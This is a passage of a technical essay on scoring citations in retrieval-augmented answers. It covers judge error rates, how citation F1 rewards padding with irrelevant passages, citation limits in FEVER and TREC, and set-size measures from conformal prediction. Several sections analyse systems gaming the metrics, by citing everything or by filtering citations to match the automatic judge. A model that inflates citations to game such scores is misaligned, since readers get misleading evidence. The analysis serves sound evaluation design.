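Partial support is difficult for language models too. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 25 automated judges on examples generated from knowledge graphs. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text says only that he stars in the film. Without training on such examples, all the judges were poor at recognizing partial support. They also did worse when the evidence required more complex reasoning. Fine-tuning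 on the benchmark raised most language-model judges above 90% in every category, although gains on generated examples may not fully carry over to real answers.

Evaluators can make the task easier by splitting the statement first. *WebCiteS* (2024), a benchmark built on Chinese web search results, uses a model to split each sentence into smaller claims and checks each claim against the sources. In the cycling example, A1 would support one claim and B1 the other. The evaluator could then apply Liu and colleagues' rule automatically, without asking a model to recognize partial support directly. Errors would remain, since the best entailment model tested in *WebCiteS* matched the human annotations 82.3% of the time.

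Scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tells its judge to choose the verdict that gives less credit when it cannot decide between two. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges examine the same AI-written answers about scientific literature. The judges marked from about 3% to 18% of the citations unsupported, and most of the increase came from strict judges rejecting citations that did support their claims.

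Goo and colleagues also tested the judges on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The last two columns below apply the resulting error rates to the running example, where true precision is 80% for the careful system and 20% for the cite-everything system.

| Judge | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations rejected | Careful system's measured precision | Cite-everything system's measured precision |
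|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 81% | 55% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 38% | 16% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 25% | 9% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 21% | 7% |

Every judge ranks the careful system first, but the careful system scores lower under DeBERTa-NLI than the cite-everything system does under AttrScore-3B, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Rankings under one judge are safer if the judge makes similar errors on each system. Qian and colleagues likewise found that replacing their entailment model with GPT-3.5-turbo changed the scores considerably but not which answers had better citations.

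An evaluator with human labels can correct the average. If a judge accepts a share *r* of supported citations and rejects a share *q* of unsupported ones, the measured precision is *m* = *rp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true precision. Rearranging gives *p* = (*m* + *q* − 1) / (*r* + *q* − 1). For GPT-4o and the careful system, that is (0.384 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.46 + 0.92 − 1), or 0.80. The labels should come from the same kind of text as the answers, because error rates can change with the subject. The correction doesn't show which citations are wrong. Goo and colleagues found that three of their judges agreed poorly on which citations to flag.

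### Long evidence

It is unclear whether long, joined sources make judges accept unsupported statements. The drop in accuracy beyond about 150 words, described earlier, came from an older model trained on single sentences. It also does not show which kind of error became more common. Hu and colleagues varied the reasoning that the evidence required, but not the length of the evidence as such.

A cite-everything system loses recall when the judge overlooks evidence, as noted earlier, but gains recall it does not deserve when the judge mistakes a loosely related passage for support. Either error can also make ALCE's precision wrong, because the leave-one-out test again has the judge read nearly all the citations together. For example, a judge might accept ten joined passages but overlook the evidence once one irrelevant passage is removed. The irrelevant passage would then appear necessary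 and score 1.

Judging passages separately avoids long inputs, but each extra citation gives the judge another chance to accept an unsupported statement. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 3% of unsupported pairs, as DeBERTa-NLI did, and that its errors are independent. If a statement counts as supported when the judge accepts any one of ten passages, an unsupported statement has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of being accepted. At GPT-4o's rate of 8%, the chance is 57%. Real errors are probably rarer for plainly irrelevant passages and are unlikely to be fully independent, so the actual chances are probably lower.

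To measure the effect of length, an evaluator can take statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a single passage, and add one, four and then nine irrelevant passages to each. If the judge accepts more of the unsupported statements as the text grows, citing everything inflates recall. If it accepts fewer of the supported ones, it is missing real support when the evidence is long. The evaluator should also vary the order of the passages, as one method in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does by taking five votes on the same passages in different orders.

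## Combining recall and precision, and what F1 rewards

Pairing recall with precision comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. A search engine that returns every document in its collection has perfect recall, because it misses nothing relevant. Evaluators therefore also measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. The F-measure combines the two, and F1 is its most common form.

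An ordinary average of precision and recall would give the cite-everything system in the running example a score of 0.60. Its F1 is only 0.33, because F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values.

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows the value of F1 with a set of 100 items, five of which a classifier should pick out. A classifier that picks nothing has an accuracy of 95% but an F1 of 0. A classifier that picks all 100 items is no better at telling them apart, yet its F1 is just under 0.10, slightly higher than for picking nothing.

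### Citing at random

Suppose a system cannot tell supporting passages from irrelevant ones. For each statement, it cites *c* of the *n* retrieved passages at random, and *k* of the *n* support the statement. On average, a share π = *k*/*n* of its citations are correct, however many it makes. Recall rises with *c*, because each extra passage may be a supporting one. Since precision stays the same on average while recall rises, F1 rises too, and the system does best by citing all *n* passages, which gives it an F1 of 2π/(1 + π).

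In the running example, *n* is 10 and *k* is 2. The chance that *c* random passages include at least one of the two supporting ones is 1 − (10 − *c*)(9 − *c*)/90.

| Passages cited per statement | Average precision | Average recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20% | 53% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 20% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

The last column combines the two averages. Calculating F1 for each statement first and then averaging gives almost the same values: 0.20, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33.

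Most of the gain in F1 comes from the first five passages. Citing ten instead adds less than 0.02 and doubles the reading from 500 words to 1,000. A system that is even moderately good at picking passages would score above 0.33, so F1 gives little incentive to cite everything here.

The incentive to cite everything is much stronger when the search works well. If six of the ten passages support each statement, citing all ten gives an F1 of 0.75, which is close to the careful system's 0.80 and better than a selective system whose precision and recall are both 70%. A developer who improves only the search therefore also raises the score for citing everything.

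### When an extra citation raises F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a general version of this result for classifiers that label items as positive or negative. Their Theorem 3 shows that a classifier that gives every item the same score maximizes its expected F1 by labeling every item positive, however rare the positives are.

They also derive a rule for classifiers that do have some information. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that 30% of the items it rates at 30% are positive. F1 over items is twice the number of correct selections, divided by the number of selected items plus the number of positive items. Selecting one more item with probability *s* of being positive adds an average of 2*s* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2*s* exceeds the current F1. The classifier should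 therefore select every item whose probability exceeds half the best F1 it can achieve.

If the best F1 a system can achieve is 0.6, for example, it maximizes F1 by including every passage that is at least 30% likely to support the statement. This threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 50%. It is lowest for the least accurate systems, so F1 rewards them most for padding.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned subject terms to biomedical articles. For each of 26,853 possible terms, they chose the threshold that maximized that term's F1. The model had almost no useful information about some rare terms, so the best threshold for them was close to zero. It assigned several of these terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The problem wasn't visible in the average F1 over all terms, because the model did well on many others.

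Averaging F1 over questions can similarly reward a system for citing everything on questions where it cannot judge the passages and citing selectively on the rest. Pooling the counts from all questions before calculating F1 reduces the benefit of this strategy, since one threshold then applies to every question. But pooling can reward citing nothing on the hardest questions.

These results do not carry over exactly, because citation recall counts supported statements, not supporting passages, so a second supporting passage for the same statement adds nothing to recall. If the careful system adds a citation to its one unsupported statement, F1 rises only if the new citation is more than 40% likely to be correct, which is half of the system's current F1 of 0.80. If it adds a citation to a statement that already has support, that threshold rises to 80%. Citation F1 is therefore stricter about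 redundant citations than F1 over items.

Systems can rarely identify which of their statements lack support, so adding citations to all of them may raise their F1. Suppose a system makes one citation per statement and 60% of these citations are correct, for an F1 of 0.60. It then adds a second citation to every statement, and only 45% of these are correct. If the errors are independent, precision falls to 52.5% and recall rises to 78%. F1 rises to 0.63, although most of the new citations are wrong.

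### Changing the formula

The table below shows how the careful system, with 80% precision and recall, and the cite-everything system score on several alternative measures. It gives scores for when two of the ten passages support each statement and for when six do.

| Score | Careful, 2 of 10 | Everything, 2 of 10 | Careful, 6 of 10 | Everything, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
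| F0.5 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| F2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| F1 above the cite-everything baseline | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F1 gain | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| F1 with averaged recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

**F-beta** is a weighted version of F1: (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). As Puthiya Parambath and colleagues explain, it equals precision when β is 0 and approaches recall as β grows. A β of 0.5 gives more weight to precision and lowers the score for citing everything. It also raises the threshold for including an item. The threshold is the best achievable score divided by 1 + β², so at a best score of 0.6 it rises from 30% under F1 to 48%. But a system that cites at random still does best by citing everything, because any β above 0 gives credit for recall. At β = 0, a system could score 100% by making one safe citation in the whole answer.

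Some evaluators have reason to favour recall instead. Gao and colleagues prioritise it because it shows whether the sources fully support the answer. Using F2 to do this would be risky, because when six passages in ten are relevant, a system that cites everything scores 0.88 and beats the careful system.

**A precision floor** gives no credit to systems below a fixed precision, such as 50%. A 50% floor rejects the cite-everything system if two passages in ten are relevant, but accepts it if six are. If the evaluator ranks passing systems by recall alone, a system can add irrelevant citations without losing rank until its precision reaches the floor. The careful system could add three and still pass, with four correct citations out of eight. If the judge made errors at the GPT-4o rates described earlier, the careful system's measured precision would be 38%, so it would fail. A floor should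 therefore apply to precision corrected for judge error.

Subtracting the cite-everything baseline from F1 and rescaling gives (F − F_all)/(1 − F_all), where F_all is the F1 for citing everything. Citing everything then scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1. The careful system's F1 of 0.80 becomes 0.70 when relevant passages are rare, but only 0.20 when they are common and the task is easier.

On a fixed set of questions, however, the subtraction doesn't change which system ranks higher. In the running example, citing nothing scores −0.50, citing one random passage scores −0.20 and citing everything scores 0. A system that cannot tell passages apart still gains by citing more. Changing that incentive requires a penalty for each extra passage. The evaluator could instead raise negative totals to zero, so that all three strategies score the same. It should do this only to the total, because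 doing it for each statement would reward lucky guesses, and citing one random passage would then average 0.20.

The baseline also takes more work to measure, because an evaluator has to judge every retrieved passage against every statement. That takes 50 judgements in the running example, compared with five for the careful system's citations alone. The baseline must use the same units as the system's score. Otherwise a system that cites all the text as one document would still get an F1 of 1.00 and a perfect corrected score.

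**Precision-recall-gain** rescales precision as (precision − π)/((1 − π) × precision) and recall in the same way. The F1 gain is the ordinary average of the two results. Citing everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so its F1 gain is always 0.50. This fixed value helps compare question sets, but within one question set, F1 gain again ranks systems the same way as F1. Precision gain is more useful alone, for checking whether a system chooses passages better than chance.

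**Averaged recall** scores each citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, then averages the scores of a statement's citations. Irrelevant citations therefore lower a statement's recall. A statement with one fully supporting citation and two irrelevant ones gets 1/3, where ordinary recall would give it 1. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* as an approximation while developing a system for an evaluation campaign.

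A system that cites at random then has an average recall of π, the same as its precision, however many passages it cites. This is the only formula above that removes such a system's incentive to cite more without ignoring recall. But it can penalize good citations. In the earlier cycling example, two sources each supported half of the sentence and together supported all of it, but averaged recall would be only 0.5. A system would usually do best by citing just its strongest passage for each statement, which leaves out evidence when a claim depends on several sources.

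### Limits on the number of citations

A simpler remedy is to limit how many citations a system may make. The limits vary widely, and so does the treatment of surplus citations that fall within them.

| Evaluation | Limit | Effect of a surplus citation within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 3 per statement | Can lower precision |
| FEVER | 5 sentences per claim | None on the main score |
| TREC RAG 2024 | 20 passages per sentence | None unless listed first |
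| TREC RAG 2025 | 100 references per answer | None unless listed first |
| TREC RAG 2026 | 3 per sentence | Can lower precision |

Gao and colleagues set ALCE's limit at three citations because more usually did not help. In the running example, this limit would reduce the F1 of a system that cites at random only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29. The reader benefits more, since the cited text falls from 1,000 words per statement to 300. They also tested ALCE against two shortcuts that did not involve citing too much: giving the top search result as the answer, and giving its first two sentences. Both had almost perfect citation scores, and only ALCE's separate measures of fluency and correctness revealed the problem.

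A limit can also hide over-citation if the evaluator applies it by deleting citations. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long documents, cuts each sentence's citations to a maximum number before calculating precision. As with Buchmann and Gurevych's score, citations beyond the limit do not lower the result, but a reader still sees them. An evaluator should either count every citation the reader sees or also remove the extra ones from the answer.

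L-CiteEval also reports the number of citations next to F1, which helps to compare systems with similar scores. On summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 43.5 with 17.7 citations, and GPT-4o had 41.6 with 22.9. The count is not very informative on its own, though. Llama-3.1-8B used 18.3 citations, about as many as Claude, but its F1 was only 20.8.

The 2018 **FEVER** competition shows how a limit on evidence can become a target. Systems decided whether Wikipedia supported or refuted a claim and returned sentences as evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, explain that a system earned credit for such a claim if its verdict was right and its evidence included at least one complete set of the necessary sentences. Extra sentences did not reduce the score, up to a limit that *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with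 Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) gives as five sentences.

| Place | Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNC-NLP | 42% | 71% | 0.53 | 64.2% |
| 2 | UCL Machine Reading Group | 22% | 83% | 0.35 | 62.5% |
| 3 | Athene | 24% | 85% | 0.37 | 61.6% |
| 4 | Papelo | 92% | 50% | 0.65 | 57.4% |

About 83% of claims needed only one sentence of evidence. A system that always returned five sentences would therefore have about 20% precision when it found the right one, close to the second and third teams' figures. Papelo had the best evidence F1 in the competition but came fourth, partly because it found complete evidence less often and partly because its verdicts were less accurate.

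Some of the sentences that looked surplus were valid evidence. The dataset paper, *FEVER* (2018), acknowledges that annotators could not find every relevant sentence and that precision penalizes systems for finding the ones they missed. After the competition, volunteers checked evidence for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets. Later researchers had little reason to return fewer than five sentences. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) evaluates evidence by recall at five sentences because the official scoring code typically expects five.

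**TREC**, the Text Retrieval Conference, is an evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its RAG track scores citations by weighted precision and weighted recall, with 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

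*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges had time to check only the first passage cited for each sentence. A system could therefore add 19 more without lowering its precision, even though the paper describes precision as a penalty for over-citation. Thakur and colleagues note that precision and recall are then identical if every sentence has a citation. With a limited judging budget, the organizers chose to cover more topics rather than check more citations per sentence.

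The 2025 track kept this method (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Its rules asked participants to list the strongest citation first, so the score measured only the best citation (TREC RAG Track, 2025). BioGen, TREC's biomedical track, has set a tighter limit of three new references per answer sentence for one of its tasks.

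The 2026 RAG track allows up to three citations per sentence, and a sentence without any scores 0 for recall. Irankhah and colleagues used a language model to delete citations that gave no support. In their own tests, this raised precision from 72.5% to 92.6% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.82. Recall stayed at 73.1% because a sentence whose only citation was wrong already scored 0. But in the answers they submitted, 24.3% of the sentences had no citation. Readers see fewer misleading sources but still have no evidence for those sentences. Irankhah and colleagues suggest revising such sentences as well as checking their citations.

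Deleting citations can also exploit the judge. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 in RAGTIME, another TREC track, where all the filtered approaches scored between 0.97 and 0.99. It notes that the filter resembled the automatic evaluation procedure. When human judges assessed citations in the RAG track, weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across methods. A developer who filters citations should therefore measure the result with a different judge, preferably a human one.

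### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can choose citations while it writes each sentence, or write the whole answer and then add citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, mostly using the same small Llama model. Besides precision, recall and F1, it measured coverage, the share of correct citations that appear in the answer. The table shows results for the most elaborate method of each kind on two datasets.

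| Dataset | When the system cites | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | While writing | 100% | 27% | 0.94 |
| FEVER | Afterwards | 83% | 74% | 0.77 |
| ALCE | While writing | 24% | 37% | 0.21 |
| ALCE | Afterwards | 63% | 75% | 0.42 |

On FEVER, citing while writing was more precise but missed most of the correct citations. Saxena and colleagues describe this as a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but it does not appear on ALCE, where citing afterwards was better on both measures. The trade-off was also much smaller on FEVER when both kinds of system used a simpler retrieval method. Citing while writing had 78% precision and 70% coverage, compared with 72% and 75% for citing afterwards.

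The FEVER result also shows that a method can have a high F1 even when many citations are missing. The method with an F1 of 0.94 had a recall of 88% but coverage of only 27%. Saxena and colleagues define recall and coverage in nearly the same way, so it is unclear why the two differ so much. They may have calculated recall only for claims that received a citation. An evaluator should state which statements count towards recall and report how many of them have no citation.

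## Scoring set size alongside coverage, as conformal prediction does

An F-score lets a system offset surplus citations with higher recall. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's single answer into a set of candidate answers, treats coverage and set size separately. The user fixes the coverage, meaning how often the set must contain the right answer, and researchers then compare methods by set size. A citation metric can work the same way, by fixing how often the cited passages must contain adequate support and then comparing how much text each system cites.

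### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model estimates how likely a patient is to have each of ten diseases. The split version of conformal prediction, as Le Bars and Humbert (2025) describe it in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, needs the trained model and a separate set of *n* calibration examples with known answers:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits the model's prediction badly. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
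2. Calculate this score for the correct answer to each calibration example.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 50%, 35%, 10% and 5% for four diseases gets a set of two.

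The method guarantees that P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the input, Y is the right answer and C(X) is the set. This holds if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets must then be larger to reach the same coverage.

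A set of all ten diseases also meets the guarantee, because it always contains the right one. The method returns this set when there are too few calibration examples, which at α = 0.1 means fewer than nine. With eight, for example, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores.

Theorists often add an upper limit on coverage, 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 91% in the example. Always listing everything would break that limit. But Le Bars and Humbert point out that a method can satisfy it trivially by listing everything for a random 90% of patients and nothing for the rest. Coverage is then exactly 90%, with an average of nine diseases per set. Researchers therefore report set size as well as coverage, and call a method more efficient if its sets are smaller.

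### Ten ways to measure size

*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) compares ten criteria of efficiency. Five apply to the prediction sets at one chosen error rate, and the other five use p-values to cover all error rates at once. A label's p-value is roughly the share of examples that fit the model no better than that label, and the set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the error rate. Smaller values are better on all ten criteria.

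| What counts against a method | At one error rate | Across all error rates | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | N: average number of labels | S: sum of the p-values | Yes |
| Having more than one label | M: share of sets with several labels | U: second-largest p-value | No |
| Labels beyond the first | E: average number of extra labels | F: sum of the p-values without the largest | No |
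| Having any false label | OM: share of sets with a false label | OU: largest p-value of a false label | No |
| Every false label | OE: average number of false labels | OF: sum of the p-values of false labels | Yes |

Vovk and colleagues call a criterion probabilistic if ranking labels by their true probabilities is always an optimal strategy. They compare this to proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. M and U were among the most common criteria in the literature, and neither is probabilistic when there are three or more labels.

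Their example has three labels with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and an allowed error rate of 20%. Ranking by probability always returns the two most likely labels. The strategy that scores best under M treats the two less likely labels as equal. It returns all three labels 60% of the time and only the most likely one otherwise.

| Strategy | Coverage | Sets with several labels (M) | Average size (N) |
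|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by true probability | 80% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Favoured by M | 80% | 60% | 2.2 |

The M criterion gives the second strategy a better score although its sets are larger on average. A citation metric that counted the share of statements with more than one citation would have the same fault. Adding eight more citations to a statement that already has two would not change the score, so a system could cite one passage where it is confident and all ten elsewhere. Vovk and colleagues allow that such criteria may still have uses, but the average number of citations, or of irrelevant citations, is a safer choice.

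### Making small sets the goal

Le Bars and Humbert aim to minimize the average size of C(X), subject to coverage of at least 1 − α. They study numerical predictions, where the set is an interval around the predicted value and its size is the interval's length. They show that, for a given model, the calibration step already comes close to the shortest interval of constant length, and that how close depends on the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a 90% coverage target, their bound gives at least a 90% chance that the interval is no longer than the shortest one with 94% coverage. With 99 examples, the bound is too loose to be useful.

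Any further gain has to come from the model. Developers usually train such models to minimize the average squared error, which does not generally give the shortest intervals. Le Bars and Humbert's method, EffOrt, instead minimizes the error that 90% of examples stay within. Similar reasoning applies to a system that ranks passages and cites the top few. If it must support 90% of statements, its developer should measure how many passages it has to cite per statement to reach that level, because the average number needed is too low for the harder statements.

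### Discounted accuracy and the two physicians

Comparing set sizes is simple when two methods have the same coverage. When they don't, an evaluator has to decide how to weigh coverage against set size. Discounted accuracy gives a score of 1/*k* to a set of *k* labels that contains the right one, and 0 to a set that does not.

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. A bookmaker pays 1 for a correct bet on a single label and 0 for a wrong one. A classifier that returns *k* labels must bet on one of them, but it may choose at random. If it favours some labels, it wins less often when one of the others is right. If it chooses all *k* equally often, it wins 1/*k* of the time whichever of them is right, so the bookmaker can pay it 1/*k* directly.

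Zaffalon and colleagues then describe two physicians who cannot tell *n* possible diseases apart. One admits this by always listing every disease, while the other instead names a single disease at random. Both have an average discounted accuracy of 1/*n*.

The physicians differ in how much their scores vary. The one who lists everything always gets 1/*n*, while the one who guesses occasionally gets 1 and otherwise gets 0. A risk-averse person prefers the steady reward. Each further gain is worth a little less to them than the last, which makes their utility a concave function of the reward. The average utility of a varying reward is then lower than the utility of its average, so the physician who lists everything has the higher average utility.

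*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) uses two such utilities. Both give 0 for a reward of 0 and 1 for a reward of 1. They differ in the value of a correct set of two, whose discounted accuracy is 0.5: u65 makes it worth 0.65 and u80 makes it worth 0.80. If *x* is the discounted accuracy, the formulas are:

- u65(*x*) = 1.6*x* − 0.6*x*²
- u80(*x*) = 2.2*x* − 1.2*x*²

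A footnote in the paper prints these formulas the wrong way round. Setting *x* to 0.5 confirms the versions above, since 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and 1.10 − 0.30 = 0.80. With two diseases, the physician who lists both therefore scores 0.65 or 0.80, depending on the formula, while the one who guesses still averages 0.50.

del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, took a different route and applied the F-measure to each set. Since only one label is right, a correct set of *k* has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/*k*, so its F1 is 2/(1 + *k*). This always lies between u65 and u80 for sets of two or more.

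| Score for a correct set | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| u65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| F1 for sets | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| u80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The choice of utility can decide which method scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a cautious one on a two-class dataset. Where the cautious classifier returned both classes, the ordinary one was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. The cautious classifier therefore scored slightly higher when returning both classes was worth 0.65, but the ordinary one would have come out slightly ahead at 0.60.

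Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose asking users how much a correct set is worth to them instead of choosing a value in advance. They write the utility of a correct set of *k* answers as (θ + (1 − θ)/*k*)/*k*, so θ = 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. Above 3, a correct pair would be worth more than a correct single answer. To find a user's θ, they show the user results from two classifiers that would tie if θ were at the middle of its possible range. At θ = 2, for example, 80% correct single answers tie with 65% correct single answers plus 20% correct pairs. A user who prefers the second classifier has a θ above 2, and the next question splits the remaining range. The same procedure could ask users to compare answers with short and long citations.

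### Scoring random citations

These scores penalize citing everything much more than citation F1 does. The table gives the average score per statement for a system that picks its citations at random from ten passages. A set of citations counts as correct if it contains at least one passage that fully supports the statement.

| Score | One supporting passage: cite 1 | Cite 3 | Cite 10 | Two supporting passages: cite 1 | Cite 3 | Cite 10 |
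|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| u65 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| F1 for sets | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| u80 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The careful system in the running example still scores 0.80 on all four, because it cites only one passage per statement. Citing all ten passages never scores above 0.21, even when six of them support each statement, the case in which its citation F1 was 0.75. A correct set of ten gets the same score however many of the ten are relevant.

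When only one passage supports the statement, however, u65, F1 and u80 all reward a system with no information for citing every retrieved passage. This is the same situation as the physicians' case, but the reward is harder to justify here because the citations look like evidence, whereas a physician who lists every possible disease is at least admitting ignorance.

Discounted accuracy removes this reward, but it also gives an informed system no reason to hedge. In *Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification*, Mortier and colleagues (2021) prove that a single label is always optimal under it. The *k* most likely labels together can't be more than *k* times as probable as the most likely one, so dividing by *k* cancels any gain from adding labels. If ten classes each have a 10% probability, a set of all ten scores 0.10 on average, and so does any one of them. With a harsher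 penalty, such as 1/*k*², a single label is always strictly better. Mortier and colleagues therefore require a correct set of *k* labels to earn more than 1/*k*.

A score of this kind cannot meet both aims. It rewards a second citation as insurance only if it gives more than 1/*k* to a set of *k* citations that includes the right one, and then it also rewards some padding by a system that guesses at random. F1 for sets is a moderate compromise. Under del Coz and colleagues' rule, a system that is 50% sure of its best passage gains from citing a second only if the second is more than 25% likely to be right.

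All four scores also give 0 to every incorrect set, regardless of size. Ten irrelevant passages take a reader more time than one, so a citation metric should also account for the size of incorrect sets. In *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) relax a different part of the scheme by giving some wrong labels partial rewards. In their example, a drone that misidentifies a leaf disease may still call in the right plant expert. A citation metric could similarly give partial credit for partial support.

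### Penalties that reward sets that are too small

Forecasters who predict a range of values face the same choice of penalty. The interval score is the length of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, the multiplier is 20, so an interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if the outcome is 15, and 10 + 20 = 30 if the outcome is 21.

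This score discourages both very long and very short intervals. Moving the upper end out by a small distance *d* adds *d* to the length, but reduces the penalty by 20*d* if the outcome lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is above 1/20. The best interval leaves a 5% chance of the outcome falling beyond each end, which gives the intended coverage of 90%.

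The original coverage-width criterion lacks this balance because it multiplies the average interval length by a factor that grows when coverage falls below the target. Intervals of zero length therefore score 0, the best possible result, even if they never contain the outcome. A citation metric that multiplied the number of cited words by a penalty for low recall would likewise give a perfect score to a system that cites nothing.

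Adding the two parts avoids the problem if the weights are reasonable. Suppose the loss is the share of unsupported statements plus λ times the average number of passages cited per statement. In the running example, the three systems then have these losses:

| System | Loss |
|---|---|
| Careful | 0.20 + λ |
| Cite everything | 10λ |
| Cite nothing | 1 |

The careful system has the lowest loss when λ is between about 0.02 and 0.80. Citing everything has the lowest loss below that range, and citing nothing has the lowest loss above it.

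*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) scores an uncertain prediction by adding its distance from the truth to λ times a measure of its vagueness, where the user chooses λ. The vagueness term is based on the logarithm of set size, so going from five labels to ten adds the same penalty as going from one to two. That would be too lenient for citations, because the reader has five extra passages to read in the first case and one in the second.

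### Comparing citations at the same level of support

For citations, the equivalent of coverage is citation recall, so an evaluator can compare systems by how much they cite at the same recall. At 80% recall, the running example gives these results:

| System | Passages per statement | Words per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 100 |
| Cites at random | 5.25 | 525 |
| Cites all ten passages for 80% of statements and none for the rest | 8 | 800 |

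The random system reaches 80% by citing five passages for three quarters of the statements and six for the rest. Unlike F1, this comparison doesn't reward padding that raises recall above the target. Counting words also captures surplus text within a single long citation.

The comparison needs systems whose number of citations can be adjusted. If a system gives each passage a relevance score, it can cite every passage above a threshold, and an evaluator can lower the threshold until recall reaches the target. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that average recall on new statements is guaranteed to reach the target. With 99 labelled statements, for example, the evaluator finds the highest threshold for each statement at which the cited passages fully support it. Using the 90th highest of these thresholds as the cutoff gives at least 90% recall on average.

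This works even if a statement has several adequate sets of evidence or needs a combination of passages. Suppose passage F supports a statement alone and has a relevance score of 0.7, while passages A and B support it only together and score 0.9 and 0.6. F is included at a threshold of 0.7, but A and B are not both included until the threshold falls to 0.6. The evaluator records 0.7, the highest threshold at which the included passages support the statement.

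### Where the analogy breaks

**Citing everything may not be enough.** In classification, the set of all labels always contains the right one, but the retrieved passages may not include any support for a statement. If ten or more of the 99 calibration statements have no support, no threshold can cover 90 of them. The system would have to cite every passage and could still miss the coverage target. It should then search again or remove the unsupported statements, because more citations would only hide the lack of support.

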